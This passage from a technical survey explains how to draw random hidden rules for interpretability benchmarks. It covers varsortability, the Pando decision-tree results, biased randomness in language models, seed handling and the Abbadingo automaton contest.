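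Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern with a quantity they called varsortability, the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A score of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the whole causal order, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the order. Their simulated graphs averaged above 0.94, while a real dataset on protein signaling scored 0.57.

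Reisach and colleagues then wrote a simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which of the earlier variables influence each later one. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two of the leading methods at the time. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, which leaves the causes unchanged, NOTEARS and the main version of GOLEM did far worse. They traced this unintended reliance on variance to the way the methods search for a graph, since early steps tend to favor links that point toward variables with high variance.

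After rescaling, the correlation between neighboring variables still tends to grow down a chain of causes, and a rule based on this identified the direction of simulated chains more often than chance. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) reports that the order of rescaled variables can also show up in R², which measures how well the other variables together predict each one. It proposes a generator that rescales each variable before producing the next. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) tested this generator in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* and found that it greatly reduced the pattern in sparse graphs but reversed it in denser ones. Three other proposed repairs also left a pattern or created a new one. One of them, the "DAG Onion", samples evenly from all the probability distributions that fit a graph, and its variances fell strongly along the causal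 order.

The shape of the random graphs can also be misleading. Several graphs often fit the same data equally well, and a method called FLOP is designed to find only the whole set. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) had FLOP pick one graph from the set at random. They compared it with DirectLiNGAM, which can in principle identify the single correct graph and whose assumptions the data satisfied. FLOP did better on random graphs of 50 variables, because those graphs had few equally good alternatives and a random pick did little harm. It did worse on simple chains, which had 50 alternatives. They argue that benchmark design "quietly" determines which cases matter, and that designers should state and vary those choices.

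These results matter for hidden-rule tests because designers add filters for good reasons and then forget that the filters give analysts information about the rule. Suppose the car network approves a car only if it meets two independent conditions, and the designers keep only rules that approve 40 to 60 percent of cars. Each condition must then let through at least 40 percent of cars, so an analyst can rule out a strict cut-off on either field. The program that votes over the family would account for this automatically if it applied the same filters.

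The best defense against patterns that designers have not thought of is to test crude methods that look only at surface statistics. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for data that changes over time, does this with variance. Rescaling its simulated data lowered the varsortability from 0.93 to 0.5. The lead of DYNOTEARS, the strongest method, over its closest competitor then shrank from 0.23 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. DYNOTEARS still scored well above chance, so the pattern accounted for only part of its success.

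### Habits that carry over between draws

Analysts who take the same kind of test repeatedly can learn the generator from experience. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research center, runs tests for AI agents, some with invented rules. Its *Science sandboxes for AI scientists* describes these rules as ones that "may have no relationship to the natural world". In one of these tests, GRNBox, an agent has to work out which nodes in a hidden network influence which others. It can force a node to a high or low value and watch how the rest respond, but it can run only a limited number of experiments. The Broad Institute has published notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote while working on three such networks, or "worlds", of 64, 26 and 61 nodes.

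Earlier attempts had led Claude to expect that the same nodes would respond strongly whichever node it disturbed, an assumption that had "scored well in an earlier entry". On the first new world, it found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.002 between the responses to disturbing one node and the average responses to disturbing the others), so it dropped the assumption. It had also expected influence to flow in only one direction, but found pairs of nodes that influenced each other.

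Other knowledge did carry over. In all three worlds, the responses added up in a simple way on the same transformed scale, and Claude used that scale from the start in the later worlds. It estimated the measurement noise in the second world at 0.040 and was more confident in that figure because it had measured 0.038 in the first. It also built a simulator tuned to the statistics it had observed, in effect a copy of the generator, to choose which method of analysis would score best. The notes show that a fresh draw protects only the features the generator varies, though they are one agent's account of its own work and do not show how many points the carried-over knowledge added.

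Designers can measure such habits by comparing an analyst's scores on early and late draws, or by changing the generator's settings without notice and seeing how far the scores fall. The rules on the Broad Institute's *Get started* page also limit the problem. Everyone gets the same worlds during a round, each agent may make one official submission per task, and the next round uses new worlds. Any feedback between submissions also counts toward the m answers in the bound, which is why the organizers of Abbadingo, a contest in recovering randomly drawn automata, told entrants only whether a submission had passed.

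### Asking a language model for a random rule

Test designers who ask a language model for a random rule may get a predictable one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in about half of the calls. It answered 7 in 97 percent of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and its simulated coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time. If a designer had used the answers from 1 to 100 as cut-offs in hidden rules, an analyst who always guessed 42 would have been right 78 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent under a uniform draw.

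Newer models have similar habits. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) had Google's Gemini models act as a guard who inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker could succeed at most 75 percent of the time against a guard who did this. Against three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, an attacker who had learned the guard's habits would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time. Designers and analysts play the same game, and here the guard lost its advantage by choosing servers itself instead of using a random number generator.

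The habits come largely from the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after this training, and in every pair the choice of numbers became less uniform. The bias also varies with the question. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models were close to uniform when they made up four-digit PINs, although they had favored numbers such as 3 and 7 in a smaller range. A designer cannot rely on a model staying close to uniform when the prompt changes. When one of the models chose a number between −10 and 10, it was nearly uniform in English but gave the same number every time in Chinese.

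Language models' choices are probably less random for whole rules than for single numbers, because the models have seen so many examples of each kind of rule. *MetaMuse* (2025) asked three models to invent new algorithms for deciding what to remove from a computer's cache. The proposals clustered around textbook methods, such as removing the item that has gone unused for longest. *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark with rules written by a language model, acknowledges that its rules may share recurring wording that other models can exploit. If the analyst is the model that invented the rules, or a closely related one, it may tend toward much the same rules.

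Language models can still help build a generator. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described a requested distribution accurately even though it could not sample from it, and Gu and colleagues found that strong models could convert external random numbers into the distribution they wanted. So a model can propose the fields, the types of condition and their probabilities, and an ordinary random number generator can make the draw. Asking the model for the random seed does not remove the bias. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested "random" 16-character strings from several models and found that all of the models favored certain characters.

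### How many rules to draw, and how to handle the seed

A few draws can be enough to test exact recovery. If an analyst limited to ten answers has at most a 3.9 percent chance of success on each draw, the chance of naming at least three of ten rules correctly is at most 0.6 percent. Three successes with a tool would therefore be strong evidence that the tool provided information.

Estimating an average score takes many more draws, because some rules are much harder than others. Zhong and colleagues tested 240 networks for each way of training the models to explain themselves, and the analyst without a tool averaged 75.0 percent, give or take 2.3 points at 90 percent confidence. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 22 points across individual networks. At the same confidence level, 50 draws would give a margin of about 5 points, and a margin of 2 points would take more than 300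 draws. Four draws would give a margin of about 25 points, far larger than the 5-point gain from the best tool. Testing each network on more inputs does not solve this, because it adds no new rules.

Researchers can learn more from each draw by giving every method the same networks and the same answered questions, as Zhong and colleagues did, and averaging the differences between methods. An analyst's results can still vary between runs on the same networks. When the automated research agent tested one unchanged program twice on a set of four networks, the program scored 83.5 percent the first time and 77.3 percent the second, and the agent switched to sets of 40.

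Each draw depends on a seed, a starting value from which the random number generator produces all its later numbers. The same seed always gives the same rule, so the number of possible seeds limits the number of possible rules. If designers pick a seed between 0 and 99, an analyst with the code can generate all 100 rules and find the right one from a few answers. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, which is enough for a family of 26,160 rules but not for a table of 1,024 random outputs. An analyst who knows about 40 rows of the table could try every seed, find the one that reproduces them and generate the rest, so the 50 percent guarantee would no longer hold. A seed of 128 random bits from the computer's operating system prevents this search. Designers should also check the code, whether a person or a language model wrote it, for a fixed seed, especially 42, which programmers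 often use out of habit.

Designers should draw each rule with a new seed and train the network with a separate one, so that they can retrain on the same rule if training fails. Replacing every rule that a network fails to learn would fill the test with easily learned rules, and the calculated probabilities would no longer apply.

The designers also need to fix the seeds before they see any results. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of looking successful on one set of draws, and its developers try ten sets and report the best, that chance rises to 40 percent. To prevent this, designers can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before they start, along with the generator's code and the number of draws. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the seed but impractical to reverse, provided the seed is too long to find by trying every possibility. After the analysts submit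 their answers, the designers reveal the seed, and anyone can check it against the hash and rerun the generator.

Publishing a hash does not stop designers from first trying many seeds in private. To prevent this, they can publish the hash of a secret value and announce that they will combine that value with a public random number drawn later, such as a national lottery result. The designers cannot steer the draw because they commit to the secret value before the lottery takes place, and keeping that value secret prevents analysts from reproducing the draw.

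## Drawing lookup tables, Boolean functions and decision trees

The guessing bounds hold for any rule family, but the choice of family determines how much structure the hidden rule has and how much credit a partly correct answer gets. A full random lookup table has no structure, while functions of a few inputs, decision trees and functions assembled from a library all have some. A rule drawn from any of these structured families can be much simpler than the designers intended.

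### Full random tables

To generate a random lookup table, designers list every input, choose a set of possible outputs and independently draw one output for each input. This is easy for ten yes-or-no fields, which give 1,024 rows, but impractical for realistic inputs. In *Pando*, five of a car's ten fields are numbers such as price and horsepower, and the fields together allow about 16 trillion different cars.

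A network can only learn a random table by memorizing it, because no row can be predicted from the others. Designers therefore have to train it on every row they plan to ask about, and cannot test it on unseen inputs. They also cannot ask analysts for a summary, because the shortest full description of the network's behavior is about as long as the table. They can test whether a method recovers particular rows, as the shuffled version of PersonaQA did with invented people's favorite foods and sports. This tests white-box methods only if the designers limit the number of questions, because an analyst with unlimited black-box access could ask for every row.

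Even a fair random table contains patterns by chance. In a table with ten fields and 1,024 rows, the field that best matches the output typically agrees with it in about 53 percent of rows. An analyst who reports a weak dependence on one field may therefore be describing the table correctly but have learned nothing useful.

### Control tasks: a random table as a yardstick for probes

Researchers first used random tables in interpretability to check probes. A probe is trained on labeled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the activations for the word "walk", without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

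Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict the part of speech of each word in English text, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. They drew the random tags with roughly the frequencies of the real ones, so that always guessing the most common tag would be about equally accurate on both tasks. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. ELMo cannot contain these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, and credited the probe only for that difference.

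| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look the same when judged only on the real tags. The large one, whose size was common in research, could memorize almost any labeling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that the first layer's small lead came from making individual words easier to identify.

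Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup with no learned parameters solves it by returning each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. When the researchers replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialized one, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially for all three probing methods they compared. A network that represents the identity of each word makes the random table easier to memorize, so subtracting the control score penalizes a probe partly for a property of the network.

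Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline. Hidden-rule tests can borrow the idea of running a method where there is nothing to find. Designers do something similar when they score an analyst's answer about one network against the rules of the others.

### Functions of a few randomly chosen inputs

A rule that depends on only a few of its input fields is fully determined by a small lookup table over those fields. The generator picks k of the n fields and draws an output for each of the 2^k combinations of their values. The rules on three fields out of ten, used earlier to illustrate the guessing bounds, are of this kind. Designers set the amount of structure through k, with smaller values giving more structure and k = n giving a full random table again.

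Even when k is small, a randomly drawn rule may be impossible to state briefly. Four yes-or-no fields allow 65,536 functions, and most have no description much shorter than their sixteen-row lookup tables. Designers who want rules that analysts can put into words have to restrict the draw further, for example to rules like "at least two of these three". They should then count the rules that remain, since there may be far fewer than there appear to be.

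The extreme case is parity, where the network answers "yes" when an odd number of the chosen fields are "yes", and "no" otherwise. With two fields, this is exclusive or (XOR). An analyst who has found two of three parity fields predicts only half of the inputs correctly, because the missing field flips the answer half of the time. Parity therefore suits designers who want to give no credit for finding only some of the fields, if the network can learn it.

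Parity rules can still be easy to recover. There are 240 three-field parity rules over ten fields (120 sets of fields, each in an odd and an even version). Any two of them disagree on at least half of all inputs, so a wrong rule has at most one chance in 1,024 of matching the answers to ten random inputs. A program that knows the rule is one of these 240 can check them all against those ten answers and identify the right one at least three times in four. A person or language model looking for a single field that correlates with "yes" will find none. The difficulty comes from how the analyst searches, so a tool that points to the right fields could appear far more informative on parity than on other rules.

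### Decision trees: how *Pando* draws them

A decision tree suits inputs that mix categories and numbers, because each branching point can test either kind of field, such as whether a car is a BMW or whether it costs more than some amount. Zhong and colleagues' generator picks d of the ten fields, with d between 1 and 4, and builds a complete tree in which every path from top to bottom tests each of the d fields once, in an order that may differ between branches. The tree splits numeric fields near the middle of their range and categorical fields, which always have two values here, by value. The generator then labels the 2^d leaves "yes" or "no" at random, requiring that 40 to 60 percent of inputs get a "yes".

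The inputs also come from a generator, which draws each field independently. In the real world newer cars cost more, so an analyst could mistake a rule about price for a rule about year and still predict well. Drawing the fields independently removes this correlation, but it also produces some unrealistic cars.

Zhong and colleagues drew 20 trees for each combination of four depths, three decisions (buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request breaks a policy) and three ways of training a network to explain itself. They trained one network per tree, 720 in all. Training changed only a small add-on to Gemma 2's weights. They kept a network only if it matched its tree on more than 95 percent of 2,000 fresh inputs. About one in ten failed, and they retrained those with a new seed.

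Besides the ten answered inputs, some analysts saw the output of one of these tools:

- Gradient attribution estimates how strongly each field's text affects the gap between the network's scores for "yes" and "no".
- Relevance patching, or RelP, does the same with modified rules for passing credit backwards through the network.
- The logit lens converts the network's internal state at each layer into the words it would predict from that state.
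- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands of features, each with a short automatic description such as "car brands and models".
- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence one another and the answer.

One competitor, tree_vote, used no language model. It is a voting program of the kind already described, run on a sample of 200,000 candidate trees, so it uses information about the family of trees but not the network's internals.

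### What ten examples and a tool achieved

The comparison is cleanest for the networks that had learned to answer without explaining. The table lists the share of the 90 remaining answers that each analyst predicted correctly, by the number of fields in the tree.

| Analyst's information | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
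| Examples, with tree_vote | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Examples and RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Examples and logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% |

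Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Their average scores were at or below the score for examples alone, with a margin of error of a little over two points on each average. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which autoencoder features to show, with the same result. These tools may have been at a disadvantage because their features came from the original Gemma 2, not from the networks with hidden rules. The researchers mixed general text into the training of some networks to keep them closer to the original, but the tools still did no better than examples alone.

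RelP gained 4.7 points over the examples. Its 2.6-point lead over tree_vote is more informative, because an analyst who only understood the family of rules could have gained the rest without RelP. Even that lead may overstate RelP's advantage, because tree_vote takes its candidate cut-offs from the values in the test inputs. The real cut-offs lie near the middle of each range, so a program that used this knowledge would do better. On the networks that had learned to give false explanations, RelP scored 78.7 percent and tree_vote 78.5 percent.

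RelP's lead is larger when the analyst has to name the right fields. Its F1 score was 78.4 percent, against 68.0 for tree_vote and 61.6 for examples alone. With four-field trees, the analyst using RelP found the fields much more often than the others did, but could not locate enough of the cut-offs to predict well. RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, its lead over examples alone was about 10 points.

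Asking the network for its reasons, by prompting it to continue from "yes, because", beat every tool in the one setting where networks were trained to give true reasons. An analyst using this prompt scored 81.8 percent there, compared with 79.4 percent for RelP. On networks trained to give false reasons, the same analyst scored 73.1 percent, below the score for examples alone.

### What each tool's scores depend on

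Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most tools failed. For 80 car networks, they turned each tool's output into an importance score for every categorical field of every input the analyst saw. They then measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field it was (such as brand or color), how much more by the field's value (such as BMW or Toyota), and how much more by whether the field was in the hidden rule.

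| Tool | Which field | Its value | In the rule or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A tool can help an analyst find the rule only through the last column. The logit lens gives some fields high scores in every network, whatever its rule, because Gemma associates their names with cars or with words in general. Among the most distinctive autoencoder features, descriptions mentioning a car's condition came up more than a hundred times per input on average, while descriptions mentioning its color never came up. An analyst who sees this will naturally suspect condition, whether or not the rule uses it.

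The random draw exposed this. If every network had used a rule about condition, the autoencoder would have seemed to find it each time. But the generator chose the fields evenly, so the same output also appeared for rules that had nothing to do with condition. A further check measured how well each tool's score separated networks that use a given field from networks that do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RelP averaged 0.90 and the autoencoders about 0.50. The logit lens got 0.22 for color, meaning that its color score tended to be higher in networks that ignored color.

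### When a filter leaves most draws too simple

The condition that 40 to 60 percent of inputs get a "yes" badly distorts the trees. Take a tree that tests one field and then a second field on both branches, with each test splitting the inputs in half, so that a quarter of the inputs reach each of the four leaves. Only the six labelings with exactly two "yes" leaves satisfy the condition. In two of them, the answer depends only on the top field, and in another two, only on the lower field. The last two are XOR and its negation.

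Four of the six balanced labelings therefore depend on only one field. Without the filter there are sixteen labelings, ten of which use both fields, and the filter removes eight of those ten. These eight include ordinary rules of the form "yes if both conditions hold", which approve only a quarter of the inputs. For example, if each condition splits the cars in half, a generator with these settings cannot produce the rule of a buyer who wants a car that is both cheap and economical.

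Zhong and colleagues write that their complete trees ensure that each rule depends on exactly d fields. But they describe no sampling step that removes trees in which a field has no effect on the output, and in *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found such trees among the released networks. (A "model organism" is a network that researchers have deliberately given a known behavior.) For each of 80 car networks, they looked for the single-field rule that best matched the network on the 100 test inputs. The next table compares the number of perfect matches with the number expected if every split were exactly even.

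| Fields in the tree | Labelings that pass the filter | Of these, depend on one field | Expected in 20 trees | Found in 20 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 35,750 | 8 | 0.0 | 0 |

The shortfall at two fields could be chance, or it could come from trees that place a numeric cut-off at slightly different points in their two branches, so that no single-field rule fits them exactly. Either way, 32 of the 80 networks effectively follow a one-field rule, where the design called for 20. The other ten two-field trees look much like XOR. The best single-field rule for them averaged about 66 percent, not far above the 60-odd percent that the best of many useless rules would reach by chance on 100 inputs.

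Analysts with ten examples scored 94.4 percent on one-field trees and 83.9 percent on two-field trees. If half of the two-field trees are really one-field trees and are just as easy, then the analysts scored about 73 percent on the other half, and RelP's score there was about 84 percent. RelP's lead on rules that need two fields would then be nearly 11 points, compared with the published average of 6.5. Trees with idle fields raised every method's score and hid part of the difference between the methods.

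Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the analyst. If all cut-offs fell exactly at the midpoint, only 110 rules of one or two fields would pass the filter, all of them parity rules. A program that listed them could usually identify the right one from ten answers. GPT-5.1, which wrote the analysts' rules, apparently did not look for XOR often enough. The real family is larger because the cut-offs fall near the midpoint, not always exactly on it. For example, one of the released networks approves cars from 2010 or earlier, which is 42 percent of the years from 2000 to 2025.

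Idle fields can also make networks with better general abilities seem easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues saw this link with almost every tool, measuring general abilities by tests of knowledge and conversation. But they also saw it for the analyst who had only the ten examples and never touched the network, whose success the network's general abilities could not have affected. The link arose because a simpler rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to a network's other abilities when training installs it. It disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well a single field could imitate each rule. One of their three-field trees depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. Another depended on brand, seats and price, and the methods averaged 63 percent.

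Zhong and colleagues protected one score, F1, from idle fields by measuring which fields affected the answer instead of reading them from the tree. They resampled each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant only if the answer changed more than 1 percent of the time. Their released files store these sensitivities for each rule. Running the same calculation on each tree right after the draw would have caught every tree with an idle field before training began.

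Redrawing such trees would not be enough, though, because at two fields only XOR and its negation would pass the balance filter. It is better to relax the filter and balance the test inputs instead. *Pando* already balances its test inputs, with half of the 100 getting a "yes". A rule that approves a quarter of all cars can be tested on such a set without rewarding an analyst who always answers "no". Designers can then draw evenly from all labelings that use every field and report results by the number of fields that have an effect.

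### Field names that still carry meaning

A randomly drawn rule is independent of common sense, but analysts may still use common sense to guess it. *Pando*'s fields have names such as price, brand and condition, and the answer is a recommendation to buy. An analyst who expects price to matter will be wrong more often than not. This lowers the score analysts get from examples alone, so a tool can raise the score just by drawing attention away from price, without the analyst learning much about the network.

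Wang and colleagues ran the RelP analyst five times on a network whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. In three runs, the analyst reported a rule about interior and price, and scores across the five runs ranged from 47 to 87 percent. The analyst's assumptions about what car buyers want may partly explain why it named price, but RelP may also have contributed. RelP's average score for price in networks that ignore price was 7.3, compared with 1.8 for color in networks that ignore color. A field's RelP score is the sum of the contributions of every piece of text in it, and a price such as $37,259 probably has more pieces than "black".

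No method's score differed by more than five points across the three decisions in *Pando*. This suggests that the particular choice of field names matters little, but the names in all three sets have meaning, so the result does not show how analysts would do with meaningless names. Because the generator picks fields evenly, designers can measure the effect of names by counting how often analysts name each field when it is not in the rule. If price comes up in wrong answers three times as often as seat capacity, the excess comes from the names or from the tool.

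Labels like "field A" would remove the problem, but the logit lens and the autoencoder descriptions would then fail for a reason that has little to do with real models. Both methods work through words, so they can't reveal anything about a field whose name means nothing. A compromise is to use ordinary words for a decision on which nobody has expectations, such as whether a parcel goes to the left or the right conveyor, given its color, its weight and the day of the week.

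### Functions composed from a library

In a library family, the rule is a short program. Designers write a set of basic operations, and the generator draws a few of them, along with any constants they need, and chains them together. In 2023 Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released FIND, an early benchmark of this kind, with functions on numbers and on text that resembled components of trained networks. Some functions had complications such as noise. An automated analyst built on a language model could run experiments on each function and then had to describe it. It often captured a function's general behavior but missed local details. Most of the functions were programs with no weights to inspect, so testing a white-box method on them would require first training a network on each one.

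Different compositions of operations can produce the same function. Suppose the library has four operations on lowercase words: reverse the letters, capitalize them, drop the first letter, and sort them alphabetically. Two steps give sixteen programs but only twelve different functions. Reversing twice returns the original word, reversing and then sorting is the same as sorting, and capitalizing and sorting give the same result in either order. Four of the sixteen programs could be replaced by a single operation or none, so designers who call all sixteen "two-step rules" make the same mistake as with the trees that have idle fields.

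Constants cause the same problem when the generator draws "add 0" or a cut-off that no input crosses. To catch all such cases, designers can run every candidate program on a large fixed set of inputs and group those whose outputs match on every input. They then draw a group instead of a program, and use the length of its shortest program as the rule's difficulty.

Analysts can also recognize operations from the library. If the operations are familiar, such as squaring a number or taking its sine, a few outputs are enough to suggest which one is involved, and the random draw hides only how the generator combined them. Designers can measure how much this helps by running the best program that knows the library, as tree_vote does for trees, and they can make recognition less useful by adding invented operations that appear in no textbook.

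## Drawing automata and grammars

The rule families described so far all take a fixed set of inputs, such as ten facts about a car. Language models and many other networks read sequences of any length, so a rule for them has to give an answer for strings longer than any in the training data. A lookup table would need infinitely many rows to do this, so designers need rules with a finite description that covers every string.

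### A rule with three states

Suppose a network should accept a string of 0s and 1s if the string is a binary number divisible by three. A machine that follows this rule reads the string from left to right and only has to remember the remainder so far, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each new digit doubles the number and adds the digit, so the machine finds the new remainder by doubling the old one, adding the digit, and taking the remainder after division by three.

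| Remainder so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | no |

For 110, which is six in binary, the machine goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and stays at 0, so it accepts the string. For 101, which is five, it ends at 2 and rejects the string. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton. Its three memory settings are called states, and the set of strings it accepts is called its language.

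To draw an automaton at random, a generator chooses where each state leads on each symbol and which states accept. Together, these choices determine how many distinct states the automaton has, because a state that cannot be reached has no effect, and two states that respond identically to everything that follows are equivalent to one. The designers need a second generator for the strings, since short strings may never reach some states.

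### The Abbadingo One recipe

The best-known generator of random automata comes from Abbadingo One, a contest that ran from March to November 1997. The entrants had no network to study. They received strings that a hidden automaton had labeled "accept" or "reject", and had to predict its labels for other strings. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, describe how the organizers made an automaton of about n states:

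1. Create 5n/4 nodes and give each one two arrows to random nodes, one for reading 0 and one for reading 1.
2. Pick a random node as the start and discard every node that no path from the start can reach.
3. Toss a fair coin for each remaining node to decide whether it accepts.
4. Keep the automaton only if its depth, the number of steps from the start to the node that is hardest to reach, is exactly 2 log₂ n − 2.

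The extra quarter of nodes in step 1 makes up for the nodes lost in step 2. If a fraction x of the nodes is reachable, the probability that no arrow from those nodes points to a given node is about e^(−2x). So x must equal 1 − e^(−2x), which gives x ≈ 0.80, and four fifths of 5n/4 is n. For n = 64, the generator starts with 80 nodes and keeps only automata of depth 10. The organizers then drew training strings uniformly at random from the 65,535 binary strings of up to 15 symbols. Fixing the depth let them use one maximum length for every automaton of a given size, long enough to leave at least five symbols after reaching any state.

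Lang and colleagues give three reasons for using random automata: they test the average case, they are easy to make in any size, and they have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning no short program can reproduce them. Researchers had been testing their methods on tiny automata such as the popular Tomita set, the largest of which has five states. A random automaton with 64 states is almost impossible to guess. The organizers estimated the number of different automata with n states as 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ / (n − 1)!, which is about 2⁵⁴² for 64 states, so identifying one reliably takes at least about 542 yes-or-no answers.

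The recipe does not work as well for the small automata that designers are likely to hide in a network. Up to renaming, there are 1,728 ways to connect and label three reachable states over two symbols. In 432 of them, the coin gives all three states the same label, so the automaton accepts every string or none. In another 268, two of the states are equivalent, so the rule needs only two. That leaves 1,028 rules that need all three states, which means about 40 percent of draws need fewer. Designers can run a standard procedure that merges equivalent states on each draw, and redraw if fewer than three remain. The 1,028 rules are then equally likely, and identifying one takes about ten yes-or-no answers. With 64 states, it is so unlikely that every state gets the same label that the organizers could ignore the problem.

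### The contest and its result

The contest had sixteen problems, one for each combination of four sizes (64 to 512 states) and four amounts of training data. An existing program could already solve the four problems with the most data, so the organizers used those for practice. For each of the other twelve, entrants submitted labels for 1,800 strings that were not in the training data. The server reported only whether at least 99 percent were right, so entrants could not improve a submission by watching its score. A cryptographic method by Joe Kilian let the server check the labels without storing the answers.

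About 25 people submitted labels, and between them they solved nine of the twelve problems. According to the contest's website, *Abbadingo One*, the first problem was solved after three days. The three unsolved problems were the larger ones with the least data.

Hugues Juillé solved the first four with a search that took a lot of computation. Rodney Price then found a better method, evidence-driven state merging. It starts by building a tree with a separate state for every prefix of the training strings, which reproduces the training labels but predicts none for other strings. It then merges states to make the tree smaller. In the divisibility example, merging the start with the state reached by reading 0 means treating a leading 0 as irrelevant. If the training data contains both 11 and 011, their labels must then match, and they do. Merging the start with the state reached by reading 1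 would mean treating a leading 1 as irrelevant, which fails if the data includes 0 (accepted) and 10 (binary for two, rejected).

With little data, most wrong merges produce no such conflict, because few of the strings they equate have labels. One wrong merge leads to others. Earlier programs considered merges in a fixed order, starting near the root of the tree. Price's program counted how many pairs of labels each merge would compare, and carried out the merge with the most successful comparisons. If each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons all miss it about once in 1,024 times. Building a 64-state automaton takes at most 65 merges, so requiring ten comparisons per merge should make every merge correct about 93 percent of the time. In the three 64-state contest problems, the best first merge had 19, 13 and 5 comparisons. Price's method solved the first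 two, and Juillé solved the third by adding a search over the first few merges.

The figure of one half arises because the organizers labeled each state by tossing a fair coin, so two unrelated states have different labels half of the time. If a rule rejected almost everything, most comparisons would match two "reject" labels and provide little evidence. Lang and colleagues expected the method's performance to decline gradually on less random automata, and a later contest, StaMinA, tested state merging on automata that resemble software.

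The contest used only one automaton for each problem, so a solution might have depended partly on a lucky draw. Lang and colleagues later ran an early version of Price's method and the older program on 100 new automata for each of the sixteen combinations. The table shows the median accuracy for the smallest and largest sizes.

| States | Training strings | Fixed order | Most evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
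| 64 | 4,456 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 64 | 3,478 | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 2,499 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 1,521 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 512 | 115,000 | 99.2% | above 99.9% |
| 512 | 87,500 | 92.3% | above 99.9% |
| 512 | 60,000 | 54.5% | above 99.9% |
| 512 | 32,500 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Price's method nearly always either recovered the automaton or learned nothing, and which of these happened depended on the draw. On 1,000 new problems with about 64 states and 2,000 training strings, the improved version solved 379 and a faster variant solved 311. The two often failed on different problems, so choosing the smaller of their two automata for each problem solved 423.

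### Reading automata out of networks

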